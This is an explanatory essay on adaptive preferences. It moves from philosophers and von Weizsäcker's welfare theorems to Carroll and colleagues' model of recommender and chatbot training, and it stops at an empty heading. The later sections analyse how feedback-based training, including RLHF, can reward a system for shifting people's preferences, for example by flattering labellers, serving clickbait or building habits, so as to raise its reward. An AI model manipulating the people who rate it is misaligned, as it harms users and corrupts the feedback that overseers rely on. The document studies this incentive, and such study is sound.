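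Begon instead separates two complaints that critics treat as one. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A widow who gives her food to her children may be acting in her own interests, especially if they will look after her when she is old, but her preference is still no guide to how much food widows should have. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he would be better off if he wanted the grapes and reached them, but nobody owes him any.

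On Begon's account, we may treat a preference as justice adaptive if the person formed it without having the central capability in question. Suppose a deaf man has never been able to get meaningful work and says that such work is unimportant. That may be a sensible attitude for him, but it is no reason to drop work from the list of central capabilities. His preference for being deaf is different, because Begon denies that using one's senses requires using all five, and cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and described the richness of a world known through touch. Most of the testimony that Barnes wants to protect would therefore count.

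Begon makes an exception for conditions such as chronic pain and severe paralysis, which remove a central capability whatever society does. People with these conditions may be right about their own lives, but she would not let them veto a capability that everyone else considers central.

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes letting people live by their own convictions from recognising them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's approach does the first, since nobody has to use the opportunities on its list. Terlazzo argues that it fails to do the second, because a state that adopts the list as an account of a truly human life tells dissenters that they have misunderstood their own lives. This objection applies less to Begon's version, which sets a person's view aside because she lacked an opportunity. That implies nothing about her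 judgement, and her view would count once she had the opportunity. But someone with permanent paralysis could never meet that condition, so her view would stay excluded.

### When later approval supports an earlier choice

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who holds it, depending on whether it is assessed before or after it forms. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person values. Once such an experience has given someone an adaptive preference, getting what she now wants can be better for her than getting what she would otherwise have wanted. But before the change, it might have been better for her to have a different experience that did not lead to an adaptive preference.

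Clips may now be better for Mara than articles, because she enjoys them and articles bore her. It could also be true that, when she installed the app, a year of good articles would have been better for her.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines how people decide to do something because they expect to be glad later that they did it. This reasoning is often sensible, as when Harman concluded that she should work on a paper rather than see a film because she would be glad the next day if she had worked. But a fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby. She would love the child and be glad she had it, but Harman still thinks she should wait.

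Such reasoning could be defended with a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for something, and that she won't be less informed or a worse judge by then, she should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal, because beliefs aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as people form attachments. The mother may reasonably prefer a world that contains her child, even if she accepts that her life would have gone much better had she waited. At fourteen she did not yet love that child, so she lacked that reason.

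She would also have been glad if she had waited and had a different child in her twenties. Since she would be glad either way, she cannot use her gladness to decide between them. Harman adds that it doesn't even show that both choices are reasonable. Choosing the option that would make her more glad wouldn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would be intensely glad, far more than if she had been prudent.

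Harman applies the same reasoning to parents who must decide whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some hearing. She argues that they should choose the implant, and admits that this view is controversial. But she thinks a deaf adult can reasonably be glad that nobody made that choice for him, because deafness has shaped who he is. Harman and Begon therefore disagree about how much a deaf person has lost, but neither needs to say that his preference is a mistake.

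Later gladness can still be good evidence that a choice was right. Harman would be glad she worked on the paper because that was the better choice. But she thinks other facts can defeat this evidence. Gladness doesn't support the choice if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from love for someone the choice affected, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

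After a year, Mara may be glad that she installed the app. Her gladness would count for something if she had tried other ways of spending her evenings and found that clips left her more rested. It would count for much less if she thought the alternative was a year of the dull articles she had occasionally seen, or if she could no longer imagine being someone who reads for an hour.

### Is it as good to change the desire as to change the world?

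The view that satisfying desires is what makes a life go well seems to have an awkward implication, that coming to want what you have is as good as getting what you want. The fox in the fable, who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach, would have done as well as if he had reached them.

Dorsey denies this in his later book, *A Theory of Prudence*. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, quotes his central example. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one set of tests left. She could take the tests, or take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but he thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. Being a pilot would be good for her only because she had taken the pill, so that benefit cannot have been a reason to take it.

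This is consistent with his claim that adaptation is a red herring. If Faith took the pill, the mistake would be her decision to take it, not her new preference or the life that satisfied it. Terlazzo and Harman also allow that a preference can be fine to have even if there was no good reason to create it.

Heathwood thinks that Faith has just as much reason to take the pill, and that other features of the example mislead us. Most people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and being an astronaut sounds like a greater achievement. He therefore offers a simpler case in which Riesen must paint his house white or grey. Riesen prefers white, but if he thought about it a little longer he would come to prefer grey, without learning anything new. He would always be glad of whichever colour he chose. By Dorsey's reasoning he should choose white at once, and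 Heathwood finds this implausible because the choice makes no difference to Riesen.

Heathwood's last case is harder for Dorsey. Steven has severe depression and will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would also make him love cold weather and the other would make him love warm weather. He doesn't care about the weather now. He should obviously take the drug that would make him love the cold, yet the only reason to choose it over the other is a preference that the drug itself would create.

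Steven's case shows that we cannot always ignore preferences that a choice would create. It does not show that they count as much as preferences a person already has, because Steven has no existing preferences about the weather to give up. If new preferences count but existing ones count for more, Faith should take the tests and Steven should take the drug that suits Fargo. On this view, Riesen should still paint his house white immediately. How strongly that counts against the view depends on how much one trusts one's intuition about his case.

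Even if Heathwood is right, his conclusion is only about what is good for the person whose desires change. It does not follow that someone else may change them for her. Nor does it follow that the kiln's owners could meet a demand for equal pay by getting women to stop wanting it, since Jayamma's contentment would not determine what they owed her.

### Respecting a preference without treating it as evidence

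Riesen's later liking for grey deserves respect, and a neighbour who repainted Riesen's house white would wrong him. But his liking for grey isn't evidence that it was the better choice, because he would have come to like white just as much. Heathwood and Dorsey could agree about this while disagreeing about Faith.

Breakey makes a similar distinction in politics. An adapted preference gives a person good reason to accept or refuse what others propose to do to her, but it is a poor basis for deciding which opportunities other people should have. A woman who can't get a job may sensibly come to prefer life at home. She would be mistaken only if she concluded that paid work was bad for women in general, including her daughters.

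Mara's preference for clips therefore gives the developers a reason not to fill her feed with articles. They could put some articles back and leave her free to ignore them, much as Nussbaum wants governments to offer opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. But if the developers cited her ratings to show that hiding the articles had been good for her, they would also need some reason to think she would have been less content with a different feed.

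## Can preferences that change with the situation still rank situations?

Mara now prefers a feed of clips, but she would still prefer articles if her feed had shown her those instead. If each feed produces a preference for itself, we learn only which one she has been using when we ask her which is better. Economist von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) compares such preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the length of the table it is meant to measure. Von Weizsäcker thinks economists have kept assuming that tastes are fixed because they wanted to judge an economy only by what its members want, and saw no way to do that if the economy had shaped those wants.

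But a carpenter could still use a rod whose length changes if he knew the rule for how it changes. Von Weizsäcker proposes such a rule for preferences and tries to prove that preferences that follow it can rank situations.

### A stalemate and a circle

The rod can fail in two ways. In the simplest case, a person prefers whatever she is used to.

| She is used to | She prefers |
|---|---|
| A | A to B |
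| B | B to A |

Whether she is in A or B, she would not see moving to the other as an improvement, so a policy that followed her preferences would leave her where she is. Under Elster's no-reversal condition, the switch in her preferences would be a warning sign, but the condition would not establish whether A or B is better.

Elster also describes someone with the opposite habit, who always prefers the city she doesn't live in.

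| She lives in | She prefers |
|---|---|
| Paris | London to Paris |
| London | Paris to London |

Every move is an improvement by the preferences she has when she makes it, so she can keep improving her situation forever and still keep returning to where she started. If she paid €500 for each move, every round trip would leave her €1,000 poorer, even though she had approved both moves. An earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005), calls such preferences "anti-adaptive". An ordinary taste for variety is not anti-adaptive. Someone who wants fish after three days of meat may have stable preferences about a month of meals, so the theory uses periods long enough to include such cycles.

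### A rule for how preferences change

A basket is the quantity of each good that a person consumes in a given period. Basket x induces the preferences that she would eventually settle into if she kept consuming x. In an improvement sequence, she prefers each basket to the one before it, judging by the preferences that the earlier basket induces. The traveller between Paris and London follows an improvement sequence that returns to its starting basket.

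The proposed rule is that a person who prefers y while she is used to x will still prefer y once she is used to y:

$$\text{if } y \succ_{\rho(x)} x, \ \text{ then } \ y \succ_{\rho(y)} x$$

Here ρ(x) stands for the preferences that x induces. If someone who lives in Berlin would rather live in Paris, the rule requires that she still prefer Paris to Berlin after she has moved and settled in. The rule also has to hold when "at least as good as" replaces "preferred to".

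Von Weizsäcker calls preferences that obey this rule "adaptive", but "status-quo-favouring" is a better name because Elster uses "adaptive" differently. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a lack of options caused it, whereas the rule concerns only how preferences vary between situations, whatever the cause. A man who came to love opera by freely going every week would obey the rule without having adapted in Elster's sense, and so would someone whose tastes never changed.

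The rule excludes the Paris and London traveller but allows the person who prefers whatever she is used to. On its own, it also allows longer circles of preference, as von Weizsäcker shows with three baskets.

| She is used to | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| A | B > A > C |
| B | C > B > A |
| C | A > C > B |

She would move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Yet she never regrets a move, because afterward she still prefers the new basket to the one she just left.

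### The two theorems

Theorem 1 rules out circles for status-quo-favouring preferences that meet three conditions. The first is continuity, which means that a strict preference survives very small changes in the baskets or in what the person is used to. The second is non-satiation, which means that the person prefers a basket with more of every good. The third is regularity, which means that if two sets of preferences give different indifference curves (lines connecting baskets she likes equally) through the same basket, those curves meet nowhere else. With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker also assumes that if x, y and z form an improvement sequence, she could replace y with some mixture of x and z. The theorem does not apply to the circle through A, B and C because that example has only three separate baskets and nothing in between.

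The full proof is long, but there is a short one for the case in which we can measure how much a person gets out of a basket. Let U(x; q) be the utility of basket x to someone with preferences q, and suppose that she gets the most from any basket when she is used to it. Then along an improvement sequence that starts with x₀, x₁ and x₂:

$$U(x_0;\rho(x_0)) < U(x_1;\rho(x_0)) \le U(x_1;\rho(x_1)) < U(x_2;\rho(x_1)) \le U(x_2;\rho(x_2))$$

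Each move raises her utility, and getting used to the new basket never lowers it, so she can't end up back at x₀, where her utility would be the same as at the start. The full proof uses only rankings, not measured utilities, but it assumes that preferences adapt fully after one period. For preferences that adapt gradually, von Weizsäcker also has to assume that utility never falls while a person is getting used to an unchanging basket.

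Theorem 2 derives a ranking from the absence of circles. It assumes continuity, non-satiation, and that, with prices and budget fixed, a person ends up buying the same basket whatever her initial preferences. Under these assumptions, there is a function V, independent of what she is used to, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

The proof concerns what she buys in the long run, once her preferences have settled. If she ends up with y when she could have afforded x, then some improvement sequence leads from x to y. Since improvement sequences never form circles, her long-run purchases can't either. It follows from a theorem by the economists Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker that she buys as if she were maximising a fixed utility function, and that function is V.

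V can sometimes rank A and B even though she would refuse a direct move from either one to the other. There may be a series of smaller steps from A to B, each an improvement by her preferences when she takes it, and no such series from B to A. V then ranks B above A.

### An example with clips and articles

The paper illustrates the theory with two goods, which could be the clips (x₁) and articles (x₂) that Mara gets through in a week. Let w be the number of clips per article that she is used to. With the parameter values that von Weizsäcker uses as an illustration, and with the two goods otherwise on an equal footing, her utility is

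$$U = -\left(\frac{g}{x_1} + \frac{1-g}{x_2}\right), \qquad \frac{g}{1-g} = w$$

The more clips she is used to, the larger the weight g that she puts on clips. (His draft prints a different formula for the weights, but this is the one that produces his demand equation.) If she is used to x₁ clips and x₂ articles, she will approve a move to y₁ clips and y₂ articles exactly when

$$\frac{x_1}{y_1} + \frac{x_2}{y_2} < 2$$

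The table applies this test to some invented quantities.

| From | To | Sum | Does she approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clips, 40 articles | 40 clips, 20 articles | 0.25 + 2.00 = 2.25 | no |
| 40 clips, 20 articles | 10 clips, 40 articles | 4.00 + 0.50 = 4.50 | no |
| 10 clips, 40 articles | 20 clips, 28 articles | 0.50 + 1.43 = 1.93 | yes |
| 20 clips, 28 articles | 40 clips, 20 articles | 0.50 + 1.40 = 1.90 | yes |

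The first two rows show the stalemate, and the last two show a way around it. Moves that pass the test can never lead back to the start, because each one increases the number of clips multiplied by the number of articles. (The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so if the two ratios average less than 1, their product is also less than 1.) That product of clips and articles can therefore serve as V, and it rises from 400 to 560 and then to 800.

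The example also meets the extra condition of Theorem 2. Suppose Mara has a fixed amount of time, clips and articles take equally long, and she is used to equal numbers of each. If a redesign halves the time a clip takes, she will at first watch about 1.4 clips for each article she reads, and the ratio will rise to 2 as she gets used to the change. She would end up at 2 whatever ratio she started from.

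### What the ranking would approve

In this example, V can rank a feed that Mara is content with below one she would refuse to switch to directly. Suppose the app switches her directly from 10 clips and 40 articles to 40 clips and 5 articles. Once she is used to the new feed, she will refuse to go straight back, and her ratings will favour the new feed. But V has fallen from 400 to 200, so the old feed was better by this standard. A long enough series of small changes would take her back to the old feed, with her approval at every step.

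V also ranks 40 clips and 20 articles above the feed she started with, although she would have refused that change if the app had proposed it all at once. To count the result as progress, von Weizsäcker relies on his Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people would rather follow an improvement sequence than stay at its starting point, even though they know their preferences will change on the way. The axiom applies only if they expect never to return to where they began, which is why he needs the theorems. He considers it a weak assumption, and it is the only part of his theory that compares one set of preferences with another.

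The economist Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds the axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for drinking and smoking. A person may want each cigarette more than the last and still not want to become a smoker. The axiom is about which path the person would choose if they could see where it led, and their preferences between one basket and the next don't determine that.

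Vanberg also points out a hidden assumption that if a person would choose the whole sequence, its last basket must be better than its first. This doesn't follow, because at the start she may sincerely think the last basket is worse. An adviser who trusted V could recommend forcing her to move directly to the last basket even though she refuses, as parents make a child practise the piano. That would conflict with the respect for free choice that von Weizsäcker wants his theory to serve. Vanberg adds that if a choice is legitimate simply because it is hers, we don't need a single correct ranking.

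This objection is strongest when someone other than Mara controls the steps. If she chose to add a few clips each month, each choice would be hers. But developers might work out that she would accept 40 clips in two stages and not all at once. She would then genuinely approve each stage, but they would have planned the stages so that she never had to consider the whole change.

It is also uncertain whether people's preferences follow the rule. The best evidence that they do is habit formation, since people tend to buy more of what they have consumed before. Von Weizsäcker also treats the success of free societies as a kind of proof, because people with anti-adaptive preferences would keep turning against whatever they had chosen. Vanberg replies that this argument considers only adaptive and anti-adaptive preferences. People's behaviour could be fairly predictable without their preferences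 following either pattern.

### Stuck at a local optimum

Theorem 2 assumed that a person ends up in the same place wherever she starts. Von Weizsäcker thinks this assumption often fails. When it does, she may settle at either of two baskets, A or B, which cost the same, even though V is higher at B. Once she is used to A, every small change she can afford looks worse. A series of improvements from A to B still exists, but its early steps would cost more than her budget. She could borrow to pay for them if she knew the series existed, but most people in her position would think A was the best they could do.

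He suspects that national health systems are like this. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care, and he thinks two of the three countries could probably improve by changing, though he doesn't say which two.

He uses the same idea to judge advertising. He sees no reason to assume that people's true preferences are the ones they had before seeing an advertisement. He objects to advertising that keeps people at an inferior resting point such as A when they would otherwise have ended up at B, and suggests that cigarette advertising may do this. Nightly notifications from Mara's app could do the same to her, but to find out we would need to know where she would have settled without them.

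### Rejected beforehand, approved afterwards

Prussia's kings had to work hard to get their subjects to eat potatoes, but the subjects later preferred them to other staple foods. Von Weizsäcker argues that people resist many projects at first and prefer them later. By a third theorem, which needs further assumptions about people's rights and social preferences, people who approve a project beforehand will also approve it afterwards. The reverse does not hold. People whose preferences favour the status quo will vote down many projects they would later have been glad of, so a society that decided everything by majority vote would stagnate.

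His remedy is the entrepreneur who launches a product that most people would have rejected, expecting them to want it once it exists. His main example is Steve Jobs at Apple. When many people then buy the product, he takes this as their agreement that launching it was a good idea.

Approval afterwards can't be enough to rank one situation above another. In the clips example, Mara would reject both clip-heavy feeds beforehand and prefer either of them to her old feed once she was used to it. Yet V ranks the feed with 20 articles above her old one and the feed with 5 articles below it. Old phones usually stay on sale when a new one comes out, so buyers move to the new one through choices they approve of at the time. The app, by contrast, took articles away, and Mara was later content because she had got used to the loss.

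### Weighing a person's selves against each other

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose members disagree, and asks her to decide on behalf of the whole group. For each way her life might go, she takes a weighted average of the utilities that her selves in that life would assign to it. She then chooses the option with the highest expected average, using her present beliefs about how likely each life is. This rule compares the two lives as wholes, so nobody has to find a series of approved steps.

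In his example, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions, and the conservation job suits her better as she is now. But people's values tend to move towards those of their workplace, so after some years in the police she would value conformity much more and like the work.

| Career | Utility for her present self | Utility for the later self that this career would produce |
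|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

Suppose she gives her past selves no weight, her present self a weight of α, and her later self a weight of 1 − α. The police career scores 3α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 7α, and the conservation career scores 5 whatever α is. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. For example, the police career scores 5.8 when α = 0.6 but only 4.4 when α = 0.8.

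In later work, Pettigrew applies this account to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew considers the worry that they may approve afterwards only because the nudge has changed their values. On his account, that later approval has some weight but does not by itself determine whether the nudge is acceptable.

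The ranking then depends on how much weight each self gets. A training objective that scores a system by the ratings people give at one moment in effect gives all the weight to their selves at that moment. Pettigrew argues for giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for example in their memories and values, but he considers this reasonable, not rationally required.

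Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory therefore gives limited guidance. In one example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. If he favours his present self, he should give. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should choose the portraits, yet it seems at least as reasonable for her to side with her later, more generous self. The theory can allow this by giving morally better preferences more weight, but the judgement about which preferences are morally better has to come from something other than the preferences themselves.

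### Putting two selves on one scale

Even with agreed weights, the utilities of Aneri's different selves have to be on the same scale. The standard way to measure utility is to assign any two numbers to a person's worst and best outcomes, then find what chance of getting the best instead of the worst she would accept in exchange for a given outcome. Because the two starting numbers are arbitrary, we could halve all of her later police self's utilities and still describe that self's choices correctly. But the 10 in the table would then become 5, and the police career would score 5 − 2α, which is too low to beat the conservation job whatever the weights.

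Pettigrew rejects several ways of fixing a common scale. One is for Aneri to imagine being each of her selves and compare them, but in the hardest decisions she often can't imagine her future self well. Another is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. A man who imagined worse and worse nightmares would then raise the measured value of a lemon ice cream, even though he enjoyed it no more.

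A preference that Aneri's new job would not affect, such as her liking for chocolate ice cream over vanilla, can at most fix the size of a unit on both scales, not where zero is. A complete description of any outcome includes her job, so her later self will value every such outcome differently. But chocolate may still improve an otherwise identical life by the same amount, which would give the two scales a common unit. The zero matters because the two careers produce different later selves, and shifting the zero for one of them would favour one career over the other.

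Pettigrew's own solution is to compare changes over time with differences at a single time. Aneri might judge that her liking for police work has grown by as much as the difference she once felt between two other outcomes. If that difference was 7 on her earlier scale, her utility for police work has risen from 3 to 10, and a second judgement of this kind would fix the rest of the later scale. He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons.

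But they require a self who can judge both sets of values. After a year with the app, Mara would have to compare how much she enjoys clips now with how much she used to care about articles. If the year had also led her to remember that interest as weaker than it was, she would rate the app too highly.

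## Why can training on feedback reward a system for changing the people who give it?

Suppose developers train the reading app to get the highest ratings it can from Mara. The app can raise its ratings by showing her more of what she already likes, or by changing her tastes to match what it shows. A training algorithm that uses only the ratings will favour whichever method raises them more.

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), leaves out the second route. It has a single reward function, a fixed rule that gives every action a number. The system learns to make the total large. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) instead has several reward functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another.

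### The parts of the model

A DR-MDP has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

S is the set of possible states of the outside world, such as which articles exist and which ones Mara has read. Θ is the set of her possible cognitive states, and A is the set of actions the system can take, such as showing her a particular item next. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and Mara moves from state θ to θ′ when the app takes action a. A single function covers both changes because showing a clip adds to her viewing history and may also change her taste.

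Finally, each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which gives the score Mara would assign to an action if she were in that state. The model can therefore record what she thinks of lives she isn't living. In her first month, she might give a very low score to a year of nothing but clips, even if she knew she would enjoy it by the end. A model that recorded only how she rates each moment when she reaches it would leave out that judgement.

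A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step. The model is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach:

$$\text{for every } \pi \ \text{ there are } \ \theta \in \Theta \ \text{ and } \ \pi' \ \text{ such that } \ V_\theta(\pi') > V_\theta(\pi)$$

Here V_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when R_θ scores each of the H steps, and the horizon H is the number of steps that training takes into account. In words, no policy is best by the standards of all the person's possible selves. Developers then have to choose an objective U, which scores a whole course of events, and in doing so they choose whose standards count.

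To say that a system influences someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. The model therefore includes an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing. An objective U creates an influence incentive if every policy that does best by U changes the course of her cognitive states:

$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \ \pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$$

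The word "every" matters because if one of the best policies did not influence her, the developers could choose it without giving up any reward. The definition does not require the change to be harmful or intended. An objective that rewarded only random behaviour would also create an influence incentive if that behaviour happened to change people.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In each state, Bob scores the system's actions as follows.

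| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants never to see conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants always to see them, even if he stops being one. No policy is best by both standards, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

One apparently fair solution is to let each Bob judge the moments he lives through. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

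$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(a_{H-1})$$

At step t, aₜ is the system's action and θₜ is Bob's cognitive state. The outside world never changes in this example, so the formula doesn't include it.

If the system leaves Bob alone for H steps, it gets a total reward of 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores each later step at +100, for a total of 100H − 200. The second total is larger whenever H is greater than 2.

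Another option is the final reward objective, which scores every step by the preferences Bob has at the end:

$$U_{\text{final}} = R_{\theta_H}(a_0) + R_{\theta_H}(a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(a_{H-1})$$

This removes the only objection in the record, because influenced Bob now scores the first step as well and gives it +100. Letting him score it might still seem wise, because people often understand an experience better once it is over.

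| Horizon | Leave Bob alone (either objective) | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

(A summary table in the paper's appendix lists Bob as a case where influence pays at every horizon. With these scores, that is true only of final reward.)

These results depend on putting both Bobs' scores on one scale, the problem that Pettigrew faced with Aneri's two careers. If we divided influenced Bob's scores by 20, his ranking of the actions would stay the same, but he would give only +5 for each conspiracy theory. Since natural Bob gives +10 for being left alone, influencing him would then never score higher than leaving him alone under real-time reward. If natural Bob minded the first step so much, he could have scored it far below −100, but influenced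 Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that all of a person's selves oppose. In another example from the appendix, a person initially gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, she gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both selves prefer to be left alone, but the influenced self gives higher scores to everything. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points. A system that learned from star ratings could similarly earn more reward by turning strict raters into generous ones, even if their rankings of what it showed them never changed.

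The appendix gives another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired again. Many people would side with energised Diana, although some would think the trainer should respect what she wants while tired. In Bob's example, it may seem right to count only natural Bob's scores. But because the two examples are mathematically identical, no objective based only on the numbers can favour natural Bob in one and energised Diana in the other.

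### Which training methods resemble these objectives?

Developers don't usually write down whose preferences count at each step. Their method of collecting feedback makes the choice for them.

| Training set-up | Whose judgement scores a step | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| A recommender maximises total clicks over a long period | The user at the time of each click | Real-time reward |
| A chatbot maximises total thumbs-up over a conversation, with a rating after every reply | The user just after each reply | Real-time reward |
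| A chatbot learns from one rating of a whole conversation | The user at the end | Final reward |
| RLHF on single answers, counting each token (a word or part of a word) as a step | The labeller after reading the whole answer | Final reward |
| RLHF on single answers, counting each answer as a step | The labeller judging that answer | Real-time reward with a horizon of one |

The last two rows describe the same training but count its steps differently. If we count tokens as steps, we can see how an answer might influence the labeller while she reads it. A flattering opening may make her more receptive to a weak argument later, and a confident tone may stop her from checking a claim. She gives her verdict only after any such influence has taken effect. If we count whole answers as steps, the training looks short-sighted, because an answer gets no credit for making her like the next one.

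Carroll and colleagues offer these comparisons as approximations that rest on three main assumptions. The system's record of a person must be detailed enough to reveal her cognitive state. People in the same state must change in the same ways, so that the system can apply what it learned from one person to another. And training must cover the kinds of people the system will later meet. For RLHF on single answers, they must also assume that a labeller returns to the same starting state before reading each new answer. Lambert noted, however, that labellers' preferences can shift while they work through many examples.

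If these assumptions fail, the reward model will blend the judgements of different people in different moods. The researchers expect that this would still create incentives to influence people, but that the incentives would be harder to predict. They also note that when a hired labeller gives the feedback, the direct incentive is to influence the labeller, not the product's users. Users would be affected mainly because what persuades a labeller tends to persuade users too.

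### Why long horizons favour influence

Changing someone's preferences often lowers a system's reward at first and raises it later. Suppose a user gives the system an average of 10 points a step, and would give 12 if her tastes changed. If changing them loses the system 500 points, its net gain over H steps is 2H − 500, which is positive after 250 steps. A larger loss would only take longer to recover.

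Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise for a simple class of DR-MDPs with finitely many states and no chance events. The person starts in one cognitive state, and a particular action can move her permanently to a second. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. The theorem says that real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon if, for some policy π and some ε greater than 0,

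$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{after}}) - \max_{\pi'} \ \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{before}}) > \varepsilon$$

Here s′ is the state just after the change, s₀ is the starting state, and π′ ranges over the policies that never bring the change about. The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the change and then follows π. The route has a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost along it doesn't affect the long-run average. After the change, the policy gains more than ε per step on average over any policy that leaves the person alone, and this gain eventually exceeds the reward lost along the route.

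The condition requires only that the system can bring about some state of mind in which the person would score it higher, on average, than she ever would as she is. For a product with many users and many ways to affect them, it would be surprising if no such state existed. But the theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it assumes that the change is permanent. Bob's case doesn't fit that assumption, because his old preferences return if the system does nothing, yet influencing him still earns the system more reward overall. If people kept drifting back to their old tastes, a system would have to give up reward each time it changed them again, and it might never make up the loss.

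### Why a horizon of one step is not a cure

An obvious response is to train the system by giving each action credit for its own reward but not for the rewards that later actions earn. *MONA* (2025) calls this myopic optimisation. Training then no longer favours an action that earns −100 from natural Bob now just because it leads to +100 from influenced Bob later.

Considering only the next item does not stop a system from influencing people in ways that earn reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which gets a lot of engagement from a trusting reader but leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives 10 points for clickbait and 6 for ordinary news, that a disillusioned reader gives 1 and 3, and that lost trust never returns. A system that considers only the next item will show the trusting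 reader clickbait, since it scores higher. After that she is disillusioned, and the most the system can earn is 3 points an item, by showing her news.

Over ten items, the short-sighted system earns 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 points, while a system that showed only news would earn 60. A system that planned all ten items together would earn 64 by showing news nine times and then clickbait. The longer horizon almost eliminates the clickbait because the system then accounts for the points it would later lose from reduced trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and with success.

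Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. It gives the system time for plans that take many steps, such as building up a habit, and time to make up for any reward lost early in those plans. It also makes the system account for harm that reduces reward later. In one constructed example, influencing people increases total reward only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Developers might find that no single horizon prevents both clickbait and compulsive use.

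A system may also optimize over a longer horizon than its developers think. Ranking items by the chance of a brief engagement, which *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes as common, has a short horizon. But a system can choose one video at a time by predicting how long the whole session will last, as Carroll and colleagues say YouTube did in 2016. The prediction for each video depends on which videos the system will show afterwards. When the system starts choosing videos with longer predicted sessions, the rest of each session changes too. Developers therefore retrain the predictor on the new sessions, and the choices improve again. If the predictions are accurate and users behave consistently, repeated rounds lead to the policy that a system planning the whole session would have chosen.

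Spotify has deliberately worked on recommending for the longer term. *Impatient Bandits* describes a Spotify model that forecasts how strong a user's listening habit with an item will become, on the hypothesis that forming such habits contributes to long-term satisfaction. A recommender that ranks items by this forecast is rewarded for changing what people regularly listen to. Some of them may be glad of the change, as many people are when they find a podcast they love. But the forecast would be just as high for a habit they later regretted, as long as they kept listening.

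### Incentives that a system never acts on

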